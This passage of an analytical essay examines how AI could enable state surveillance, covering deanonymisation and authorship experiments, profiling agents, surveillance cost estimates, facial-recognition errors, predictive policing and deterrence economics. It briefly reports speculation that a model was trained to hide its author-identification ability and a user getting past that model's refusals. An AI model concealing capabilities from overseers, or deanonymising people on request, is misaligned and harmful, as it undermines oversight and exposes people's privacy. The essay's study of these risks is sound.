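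Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most. The users had linked to their real identities, so they probably hadn't been careful about what else they revealed. A more realistic test used interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and named nobody for the other 22. The researchers had to judge by hand whether the matches were correct.

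People are also easier to identify when they write more. In another experiment, the team split film fans' comments on the discussion site Reddit into two sets and tried to match those by the same person, using only their opinions of films. The system matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues point out that their models use the same clues as a skilled human investigator, so the main change is in cost. China's two police lists cover up to 13 million people by the upper estimate, and running the agent on all of them at $4 each would cost about $52 million. The police could learn which accounts some of those people were using, but not what they were planning.

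### Recognising a writer

Some models can identify an author without biographical clues. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which named Piper as the most likely author. It did the same with a school progress report, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle on a similar test, in which Claude identified her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel.

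Both are prolific writers, but Stevens (2026), self-described as "one of the most minor Internet personalities", repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* and got the same result. The model failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. It sometimes named other members of the same circle instead, perhaps because friends pick up each other's writing habits.

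The next version of the model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much worse at this. A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that it refused far more often and, when it did guess, never identified the same minor writer. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability or the ability had been lost. One commenter still got Opus 4.8 to identify them from 500 words of an unpublished post.

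Later models can identify who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in November. One of the team had helped run a machine learning conference in 2020 and had access to 15,136 unpublished reviews of submitted papers, written by 3,342 reviewers. The model was given a single review, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the reviewer's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of the reviews.

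Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. Fable 5.2 was right about 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by people who had been inactive there.

The likely reason is that a model recognises people whose writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues asked the models how familiar they were with each person, giving only a name or username, and the answers predicted the results well. Fable 5.2 identified 76 percent of the conference reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. So for now this ability exposes journalists, academics and keen forum users, but not most other people. A government that holds its citizens' messages could supply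 samples of those other people's writing, though the experiment didn't test this.

A government could also use the models' stated confidence to decide which answers to act on. Fable 5.2's answers with a stated confidence of 25 percent or higher were right 87 percent of the time.

The available defences are weak. Rewriting a text with another AI cut Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 17 to 10 percent, and on a smaller set of private reviews from about 41 to 15 percent. Deleting old posts does not affect models that have already learned from them. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused under 2 percent of the requests, and a government running its own model could presumably remove the refusals. Forgery may be a bigger problem for the watchers, because a match in style is poor evidence if anyone with the same model can fake it. Opus 5.5 could write comments in the style of some of the users it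 recognised. For 45 percent of the users it recognised best, it then attributed at least one of its own forgeries to the user it had imitated.

### Inferring what people leave out

A government that knows who wrote something may also want to learn things the writer never mentioned. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could classify people as Republicans or Democrats from their online posts. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum.

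GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could also infer people's political leanings with some accuracy from posts about other subjects. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, it scored only 0.61 when it judged Reddit users by their comments in a single non-political forum. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgments across all of a user's non-political forums. On Debate.org, the score was 0.69. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about sport, music or fashion, and mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift also helped.

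So the method works much better with many scraps of text about one person, which a government with bulk data has. However, the Reddit users were committed partisans, so their views were probably easier to infer than a typical voter's. But GPT-4o is more than two years old, and current models would probably do better.

Photographs also reveal more than people intend. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models could locate 500 everyday photos from California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. GPT-5 had the best result for precise location, placing 22 percent of the photos within 1,850 feet when given three guesses for each. California law treats location data that precise as sensitive personal information. Excluding the Claude models, which often gave no usable answer, the reasoning models were on average about twice as accurate as ordinary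 people who could search the internet. When the only clue was a reflection in a car or a window, the models succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

How well AI can work out where a photo was taken seems to depend mostly on what the photo shows. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models and found 61 percent accuracy on images like those on social media, but poor results on generic street views. A government that can already track phones gains little from this when locating its own residents. It gains more when locating people abroad or anyone who left their phone at home, and when working out where old pictures were taken.

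Combining such clues can reveal more than any of them does alone. In an example from *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an anonymous student posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the name blacked out, and says it is for their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors' affiliations. An agent that reads all of this can find the student's name.

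The same team built an agent to compile profiles and tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The researchers chose academics because they publish an unusual amount about themselves. The agent started with each person's name and employer. The version that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an average of 96 statements per person, of which 93 percent were correct, while human experts produced about 15 in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. The team estimates that each profile cost under $3. Each of the agent's profiles contained about seven false statements, which could do real harm in a police file.

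### What it would cost to watch everyone

All of these experiments used text or pictures that people had already produced. Total surveillance would also cover what people do and say all day. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Bostrom, describes how that might work in a "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads video and sound continuously, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer over an audio link or send a police unit or a drone.

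Bostrom writes that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. That requires world output above $14,000 per person. In 2019, output was around $11,000 per person at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 1.2 percent. Adjusted for differences in local prices, output was around $18,000 per person, which puts the cost at about 0.8 percent. Bostrom doesn't say which measure he used, but only the adjusted one fits his claim for that year. Output at market rates has since grown to roughly $14,000 per person, so the claim is now about right on either measure. Market rates are probably better for estimating the cost of cameras and computing, which have similar prices everywhere, while adjusted figures are probably better for the officers' wages.

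Bostrom assumed the $140 figure and did not estimate what the system would really cost. We can estimate one part of that cost, the interpretation, from current AI prices. AI companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word or a small piece of an image or sound. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model it designed for cheap bulk work. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 in June 2026, according to the price comparison site LLM Suite.

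The table assumes that a person is awake for 16 hours and speaks about 16,000 words (about 21,000 tokens) a day, and that each frame of video takes 250 tokens.

| Input | Tokens per day | Cost per year at $0.10 | Cost per year at $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of everything a person says | 21,000 | $0.77 | $2.30 |
| Video, one frame every ten seconds | 1.44 million | $53 | $158 |
| Video, one frame every second | 14.4 million | $526 | $1,577 |

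At the higher price, a model could read everything that a population the size of East Germany's said in a year for about $38 million, whereas the Stasi could not keep up even with its phone taps. Having the model also write a daily note of about 500 tokens on each person would add less than 50 cents per person per year, at Google's price of $2.50 per million output tokens.

Watching is still expensive. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds costs less than Bostrom's $140 at the older price and slightly more at the newer one. That would show someone cooking dinner but could easily miss them handing over an envelope. Analyzing one frame every second costs nearly four times Bostrom's figure at the older price and eleven times at the newer one.

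The table leaves out the costs of the tags, mobile data, storage, officers and turning speech into text. Google counts 25 tokens per second of sound for one of its live audio models. At that rate, having a model process the sound directly for 16 hours a day would cost about $158 per year at the higher price. But a government with its own computers would not have to pay Google's profit margin, and its software could skip the hours when someone sits at a desk and nothing changes.

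A bigger problem is that a cheap model may interpret text poorly. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the lightweight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly identified the author for 5 percent of the conference reviews, compared with 55 percent for Fable 5.2. The researchers left Fable 5.2 out of the largest of their other tests because it cost too much to run. A government could get around this by having a cheap model screen everything and pass anything suspicious to a better one, much as Lermen and colleagues did with their 100 candidates, but the better model would not receive anything the cheap one missed.

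At current prices, a rich government could afford to have AI read nearly everything its citizens write, and process everything they say where it has microphones. It could afford to have AI watch continuous video of everyone only at a low frame rate. Both estimates could change quickly. The price of a given product line does not always fall, since the newer Flash-Lite model costs three times as much as the older one, but the price of a given level of ability might.

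### Amodei's projection

Amodei's essay goes much further than any of the experiments. It concerns what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it could be a year or two away, but he stresses that AI may progress more slowly and that he isn't claiming any of the dangers he describes is certain or even likely.

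In Amodei's scenario, a government uses such an AI to break into any computer system in the world and to read and interpret all electronic communications. If it can build or take over enough recording devices, it does the same with in-person conversations. It then lists everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people who have never shown it openly. It also looks across billions of conversations to detect disloyal groups as they form, and can "stamp them out before they grow". He calls the result a true panopticon, on a scale that does not exist today even in China.

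The claim about breaking in depends on one country having a large lead in AI. Amodei thinks attack and defence may be fairly evenly matched in computer security, but he argues in a footnote that countries without the most powerful AI could not defend themselves against it. Breaking in matters less for surveillance at home, because a government can often order local phone and internet companies to hand over their data. It would mainly help with foreign services and with encrypted messages, which an intruder can read on the phone itself.

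The best supported part of the scenario is that a government could read everything. It could do so without powerful AI if it had access to the data and, on the estimate above, a few dollars per person.

The list of opponents is harder to assess. Lee and colleagues tested a small version of the task, in which GPT-4o inferred people's politics from their posts about other things. But GPT-4o had to choose between two groups of equal size, whereas a government's opponents may be a small minority who are trying to hide. Amodei claims that the list could even include people whose disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do. For someone who leaves hardly any trace, a model would have to go by their age, job, friends and tastes. Those details could show only that the person resembles known opponents. The list would therefore include many loyal citizens, though a government like the one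 in Xinjiang might accept that.

The last step, responding, has the least evidence. Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He thinks AI could remove this restraint, for instance by having armed drones follow every citizen. None of the experiments described here tested anything like this.

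Bostrom's version still uses human officers, so we can estimate how many it would need. Suppose the software flags each person once a month and an officer spends five minutes on the feed each time. That comes to one hour per person per year. A country of ten million people would need about 5,600 full-time officers, roughly a tenth of what the Stasi had for the same number of people. If the software flagged everyone once a day, the country would need about 170,000, or three times the Stasi's rate.

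## Could an AI system detect every deviation?

A man walks out of a department store wearing a coat he hasn't paid for. A camera at the door and a tag on the coat are enough to detect this. Establishing that he stole the coat is harder, because theft usually requires intent and he may have forgotten he had it on. Predicting the evening before that he would take it would be harder still.

Detecting every deviation would involve three tasks: detecting visible acts, identifying offences that depend on intent or context, and predicting future acts. Machines already detect visible acts well where they have sensors. Their record at prediction is poor, partly because the acts that governments most want to predict are very rare.

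### Rare plots and common offences

Suppose that 3,300 people in a country of 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, are plotting terrorist attacks. The government screens everyone with a detector that flags 99 percent of the plotters and only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

The detector would flag 3,267 plotters. It would also flag about 330,000 of the 329,996,700 people who aren't plotting, so only about one in a hundred flags would be correct. This happens because plotters are much rarer than the detector's mistakes, even though those mistakes are rare too. Statisticians call the wrong flags false positives, and the share of plotters in the population, here one in 100,000, the base rate.

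Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing innocent people at about this ratio if attackers had already destroyed a few cities, but most governments would want better odds. Half of the flags would be right if the detector wrongly flagged only about 1 in 100,000 innocent people, a hundred times fewer than before. A second check with the same error rates as the first would help even more if it made its mistakes independently, leaving 3,234 plotters and about 330 innocent people flagged.

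| Target and method | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters, 0.1% false positives | 3,300 | 3,267 | 330,000 | 1% |
| Plotters, 0.001% false positives | 3,300 | 3,267 | 3,300 | 50% |
| Plotters, two independent checks at 0.1% | 3,300 | 3,234 | 330 | 91% |
| Speeders, 0.1% false positives | 33 million | 32.7 million | 297,000 | 99% |

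Independent checks are hard to find. Suppose that one in ten of the innocent people flagged would look suspicious to any method that used the same records, perhaps because they write thrillers or study terrorism. All 33,000 would fail the second check too, along with about 300 others, and only one flag in eleven would be right. The example also assumes that the government runs the detector only once. If the detector ran every day and made new mistakes each time, it would raise about 120 million false alarms a year.

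Screening could still be useful, because a single pass would narrow 330 million people down to about 333,000. If an AI agent could investigate each of them for $4, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid per attempt to identify a forum user, the second round would cost about $1.3 million. The base rate is therefore a much stronger argument against arresting people because of one flag than against watching them.

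Two checks would also miss 66 of the 3,300 plotters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 330 people in this country, would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. The checks would miss about seven of them, which is too many if each could destroy a city.

Speeding is much easier to police. Suppose that 33 million of the 330 million people break a speed limit on a given day, and that the detector has the same error rates. Because speeders are so common, 99 percent of its flags would be right, but it would still wrongly flag 297,000 people, almost as many as in the search for plotters. A government that wanted to punish every breach of a rule would do best to start with a petty one that many people break in public.

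An AI system could not catch every speeder. All instruments have some error, so a camera can't reliably distinguish a car at the limit from one that is a fraction of a mile per hour over it. The government would have to either fine some drivers who kept to the limit or let off some who broke it.

### Recognising faces

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is achievable for some tasks. London's live facial recognition has done better, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. But matching faces is easier than detecting plots. The software can compare each face with a photo, and engineers can test it on thousands of pictures of people whose identities are known. To test whether a detector catches 99 percent of plotters, they would need several hundred known plotters, including some of a kind that has never been caught.

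Two British trials show how much the base rate matters. The Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests and raised only one false alert in six months, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got a single alert, which was false. Both trials had a false alert rate of roughly one in half a million. Nearly every alert in Croydon was correct, but the stations produced no correct alerts, either because few wanted people walked past the cameras or because the system failed to recognise them.

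Nobody can count the faces that a facial recognition system misses in a real crowd, so the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used footage of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the system, a commercial product, recognised the volunteers 89 percent of the time and so missed about one pass in nine. The rate varied from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another at Piccadilly Circus. The weather was sunny, and the police had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera.

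Longer watchlists led to more false alerts. The system would raise one false alert for every 57,000 passers-by who weren't on the list if it held 1,800 pictures, and one for every 5,700 if it held 18,000. These estimates are rough because they are based on false alerts for just three of the volunteers.

The length of the watchlist matters a great deal for zero tolerance. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the journalist Mark Wilding (2026) imagines cameras in every public space that look for anyone wanted for any offence, including unpaid parking tickets and expired visas. If such a system worked perfectly, he writes, it would bring about an age of "total law enforcement". Suppose the list had 1.8 million pictures and false alerts kept rising in proportion to its length. The system that the laboratory tested would then raise one false alert for every 57 innocent passers-by. The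 Metropolitan Police had a much lower rate of false alerts in the street, with a list of about 17,000, and scaling up that rate gives one for every 2,800. Correct alerts would also become more common, so the share of alerts that were correct might not fall. But on a street with 50,000 passers-by a day, even the lower rate would mean about 18 false alerts a day.

Police can reduce false matches by demanding a closer resemblance, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the software that British police use to search their national database of custody photos. At a strict setting, the software made no false matches and found about 92 percent of the people who were in the test database. At a looser setting, it wrongly returned a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people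 who weren't in the database, compared with 4.0 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women.

British police forces chose the looser setting for facial recognition. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the forces had complained that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A surveillance system's error rate therefore depends partly on what its users want, and better software won't necessarily lower it.

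The live systems may have a similar bias, but there have been too few false alerts to tell. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The police say the imbalance is not statistically significant.

### Wrongful arrests

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American research group, counts at least 16 known cases in which police wrongly arrested someone because of a facial recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. That is few compared with the number of searches, since British police alone run more than 25,000 a month on their national database. But many people never learn why the police suspected them, and an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer said officers sometimes deliberately don't record their use of AI.

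One of the 16 or so is probably Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes her lawsuit, which accuses a Fargo detective of seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match. Police had run the photo from a fake identity card used by the thief through the software. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that officers wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. According to the lawsuit, Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. Prosecutors dropped the charges after bank records placed her in Tennessee during the thefts.

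Those bank records were an independent check because any errors in them would be unrelated to Lipps's appearance. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo applied a simpler safeguard when they reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

Having a person compare the two faces is a much weaker check, because the software has already selected them for looking alike. In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary in a town more than 100 miles from his home. Officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest. Wilding reports that when Choudhury asked the officers interviewing him whether the suspect looked anything like him, they laughed at how different the two men looked. By then he had spent about ten hours in a cell. His photo was in the database only because the police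 had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021 and kept it after releasing him without charge. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had arrested even though he was only 32nd on the software's list of possible matches.

American courts may start to require better corroboration before an arrest. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the man who sued had spent time in jail over a bad cheque, although he could show that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented it.

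### Intent and context

Even a correct match may not prove that someone committed an offence. Fargo's police chief at the time pointed out that a person whose photo appears on a fake identity card hasn't necessarily used the card. Even if the software had identified the face correctly, the police would still have needed to show who was at the bank counter.

For many offences, the police also need to know what people meant or what they had agreed. A camera can record a woman taking cash from her flatmate's drawer, but if the flatmate owed her the money, it may not be theft. The same punch can be an assault or self-defence, depending on what happened a few seconds earlier. Someone who texts "I'm going to kill him" because their brother ate the last slice of cake has made no threat.

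Unlike a speed camera, current AI can use context to judge whether something is a deviation. A language model with access to both flatmates' messages might find the loan, and it could tell from the rest of a family chat that nobody is in danger. Stross's example of a possibly defamatory email about a colleague also looks easier now, since a model could look up the colleague and check the claim. The more a government records, the more context the model has, so total surveillance would make these judgments easier, as well as making visible acts easier to notice.

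It is unclear how often the model would be right. Nearly all angry messages are harmless, so the low base rate of real threats would again lead to false alarms. The records can also be wrong, or the model can misread them. A single false statement, like those Chen and colleagues found in their agent's profiles, could make a debt between flatmates look like a theft.

### Predicting crimes

Police forces have tried for more than a decade to predict crimes with software. Most programs forecast where crime will happen, based on the theory that some places have much more crime than others, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The best known is PredPol, later renamed Geolitica.

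Predictive policing software has had poor results. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which almost never matched a reported crime. Los Angeles dropped the program in 2020 after its police inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Patrols might have deterred some of the predicted crimes, making the software look worse than it was, so the best test is a randomised field trial. A 2024 review that screened 161 studies found only six that met this standard and also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

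Police data are part of the problem because they show where officers made arrests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that arrests are a poor proxy for offending. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they find more offences there, and the software then sends them back. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that PredPol predicts policing more than crime.

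Other programs score individual people. Chicago's police used a "heat list" of residents they thought likely to be involved in violence, and acknowledged that one factor was whether the person had been shot before. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) pooled the research on such tools. Some newer, larger tools performed better, but the evidence did not support routine use of most of the tools studied.

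*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains why tools that seem to rank people fairly well still produce so many false flags. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In the available data, 17 percent of defendants went on to commit a violent offence, and the program wrongly labelled about 9 percent of the others "high risk". If only 3 percent of a group were going to be violent, the same error rate would make about three out of four flags wrong, even if the program caught every violent person. A much stricter cut-off could make most of the flags right, but the program would then miss most of the people who were going to be violent.

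The same paper gives an example of two groups, each with 3 percent violent members. Police watch one group more closely, so its peaceful members have more on file that looks like a risk factor. More than half of the flags are correct in the less-policed group, but only 11 percent are correct in the other.

These tools are all much simpler than current AI. None of them read people's messages or followed their movements all day, and a system that did both would probably predict much better. The evaluations show that police records are a bad basis for prediction, but we can't infer much from them about how well an AI could predict with total surveillance.

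Some of what governments call prediction is the detection of preparations. Barez, Friend and colleagues write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that platforms like the one in Xinjiang change the purpose of surveillance from documenting transgressions to anticipating them. But a man who has bought chemicals and rented a van under a false name has already done something a system could detect. Bostrom's proposal relies on this kind of detection to intercept people who have begun to prepare an act of mass destruction. He says its feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether the system can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit.

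By these criteria, a bomb plot that takes months is a fairly good target, but a fight outside a pub is a bad one because there may be nothing to observe until seconds before the first punch. An AI might identify one of the men as violent when drunk, which would justify warning the doorman. But he goes out drinking every week and has hit someone twice in his life, so a system that flagged him every Friday would nearly always be wrong.

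### Encryption and private rooms

A detector also needs access to the evidence. Encryption that works properly scrambles a message so that only the devices at each end can read it. A government that intercepts the message can't read it, though it may still learn who contacted whom and when. Nor can a government analyse a conversation in a room where it has no microphone.

Bostrom argues that a government with enough cameras doesn't need to break encryption. In his High-tech Panopticon, the authorities could watch what people type and what appears on their screens. People could take off their surveillance tags only in places with other adequate sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Barez and colleagues want more research on technologies that protect privacy, but they concede that encryption alone doesn't stop a government from making people install cameras.

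This is right if the government has already put sensors nearly everywhere, but until then encryption protects a great deal. Reading messages off a screen would also require sharper and more frequent pictures than the cheap video priced in the previous section, so it would be expensive. A government would probably find it easier to get the messages from the devices, by law or by breaking in, as in Amodei's scenario. Bostrom noted in 2019 that states' capacity for surveillance was growing more clearly in the physical world than online, where encryption and anonymity tools were spreading.

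The obstacles are therefore mostly cost and politics. It is physically possible for a government to put a microphone in every kitchen, and a superintelligence might make it cheap. But someone would still have to decide to do it, and the residents would have to tolerate it or be unable to resist.

### What a superintelligence couldn't detect

A superintelligence might remove many of the other limits too. Better software could miss fewer faces and confuse fewer people with their lookalikes. It could check each flag against independent evidence, such as the bank records in Lipps's case, before anyone made an arrest. It could also work out which police records reflect crime and which reflect where officers happened to be. These are all engineering problems, though some may turn out to be very hard.

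Greater intelligence doesn't help when the facts have left no trace. If two people made a promise aloud ten years ago and now remember it differently, no later analysis can recover what they said. Total surveillance would make such cases rarer over time by recording new promises. A private intention may also leave no trace, especially if the person acted on impulse and isn't sure what they intended. And if someone hasn't yet decided whether to do something, there is no decision to find, so a superintelligence could at best estimate accurately how likely they are to do it.

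Some laws are vague, such as those prohibiting "unreasonable" noise or "careless" driving, and people who agree about everything that happened may still disagree about whether someone broke them. If two competent judges would decide a case differently, a detector can't be right about it in the way it can be right about whether a car ran a red light. It might predict a particular judge's decisions extremely well, but then the outcome would depend on which judge's decisions it was trained on.

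A government could get around this by changing the rules to suit the sensors. It could replace "unreasonable noise" with a number of decibels, and "loitering" with standing in one place for more than two minutes. Speed limits already replace a judgment about dangerous driving with a number that a camera can check. Many legal systems also have strict liability offences, for which intent doesn't matter. If theft became one, the man in the unpaid coat would be guilty as soon as he passed the door, even if he had forgotten he was wearing it. If more of the law took these forms, a machine could detect a much larger share of breaches without understanding people any better.

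## If every offence were detected, would every offence be punished?

In 2002, cannabis possession in Britain carried a maximum penalty of five years in prison. If each of the roughly 18 million people who had smoked it had served the maximum once, they would have spent a total of 90 million years in prison. Parliament could keep this law because the police never caught most of the people who broke it.

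*The Panopticon Singularity* uses the cannabis law to argue that legislators don't expect the police to catch everyone. They often pass a law to show voters that the government is doing something and to warn criminals that they will suffer if caught. Legislators also assume that criminals weigh the reward of a crime against the risk and severity of punishment, and they set penalties expecting most crimes to go undetected.

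Other laws survive because repealing them is harder than ignoring them. Most British people under 50 wanted to decriminalise cannabis, but about a quarter of the population strongly opposed it. Until shortly before Stross wrote, politicians thought supporting decriminalisation would end their careers. Massachusetts still had a three-month prison sentence for sex between unmarried people. Stross also lists lapses that hardly anyone avoids, such as filing a form late, misremembering a fact in an official statement or leaving a cash receipt out of a tax return. He writes that if the police knew everything and always enforced the law, we would all "be found guilty of something".

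Stross is almost certainly right about guilt, but guilt doesn't always lead to punishment. The police in the essay have both complete knowledge and "a robotic compulsion" to enforce the law, and they could have the knowledge without the compulsion. Officials who knew about everyone's offences could ignore most of them and punish only the people they disliked. That might be worse than zero tolerance, because zero tolerance would at least apply to everyone, including the officials' friends.

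### The price of an offence

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in some other way. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is what the offender gains in money and satisfaction, p is the chance of conviction, f is the penalty in money, and U converts money into utility. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the offender's expected utility simplifies to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty.

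| Chance of conviction | Fine | Expected penalty per offence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 20% | $250 | $50 |
| 100% | $50 | $50 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A $1,000 fine with a 5 percent chance of conviction deters a risk-neutral person as much as a certain $50 fine. A government that convicted every offender could therefore cut the fine by 95 percent without encouraging anyone to offend. If it left the fine at $1,000, a person who littered once a week would pay $52,000 a year instead of an average of $2,600.

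Someone who likes gambling would rather face a small chance of a large fine than a small fine that is certain. A certain fine of less than $50 could deter this person as much as the old system did, while someone who hates risk would need a certain fine of more than $50. Becker thought most offenders liked risk. Judges generally believed that the chance of conviction affected crime more than the severity of the penalty, and two early studies of seven American felonies usually found the same.

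Governments have often relied on harsh punishment because detection was expensive. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. According to Becker, they did so because catching more would have required more police, judges and juries, whereas harsher sentences for a few had no obvious cost. In the 1960s, wages and salaries still made up 85 to 90 percent of American police spending. AI could do much of that work, which would weaken this reason for harsh punishment.

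Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit. He proposed choosing p and f to make the total loss as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment. Its b is about zero for fines, because someone else receives the money, and more than one for prison, which costs taxpayers as well as the prisoner.

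If AI reduced C to nothing and the only penalty was a fine, only D would remain. D is smallest when the harm from one more offence equals the offender's gain, and a fine equal to the harm would achieve this if every offender had to pay it. A driver who was late for a flight could speed, pay a fine for the risk to other people and still consider it worthwhile. This would be zero tolerance, because every breach would bring a penalty, but it might feel more like paying a toll than living in a police state.

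Even small fines add up if there are enough rules. The woman who jaywalked to her car and later chewed gum by a fire exit committed six offences in a day, not counting the email that her mail program blocked. At $50 per offence, she would owe $300.

Total detection therefore permits mild penalties, but a legislature still has to vote for them. It also doesn't guarantee punishment. In Becker's model, p is the chance of conviction, so even with total detection, p reaches 100 percent only if someone or something convicts everyone detected.

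### One speed limit and 52 programs

A government that wanted to fine every breach would have to decide what counted as one breach. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues showed how much this choice matters even for a speed limit. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how they gave computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, the speed limits and speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. The students had two weeks to write programs that issued mock tickets. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, while others received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

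*Strict-ish liability*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy institute, discusses an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote programs to issue speeding tickets for the same hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets for the trip, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none.

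Every program used the same record of the car's speed, so differences in detection can't explain the result. The programmers had to decide whether a minute above the limit counted as one offence or dozens, whether a longer offence was a worse one, and whether to overlook small excesses. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit.

These choices make it hard to convert existing fines into fines that would be charged for every offence. Suppose a driver gets one $200 ticket every two years and makes a thousand trips in that time. If each trip contains 500 offences, a fine of 0.04 cents per offence would cost the driver the same amount. If a program groups the readings into five offences per trip, the equivalent fine is 4 cents.

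The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), every programmer said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Hartzog and colleagues conclude that people should keep some discretion, because programmers have to make every decision in advance and can't foresee every circumstance. For example, someone may speed to get a patient to hospital, which the law may excuse as a necessity. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2013, because a language model could read the driver's explanation and the hospital's records afterwards and cancel the ticket. It could also treat similar drivers alike. Hartzog and colleagues accept that such consistency is an advantage of automation, since officers can use their discretion to favour some people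 over others.

### How cameras work in practice

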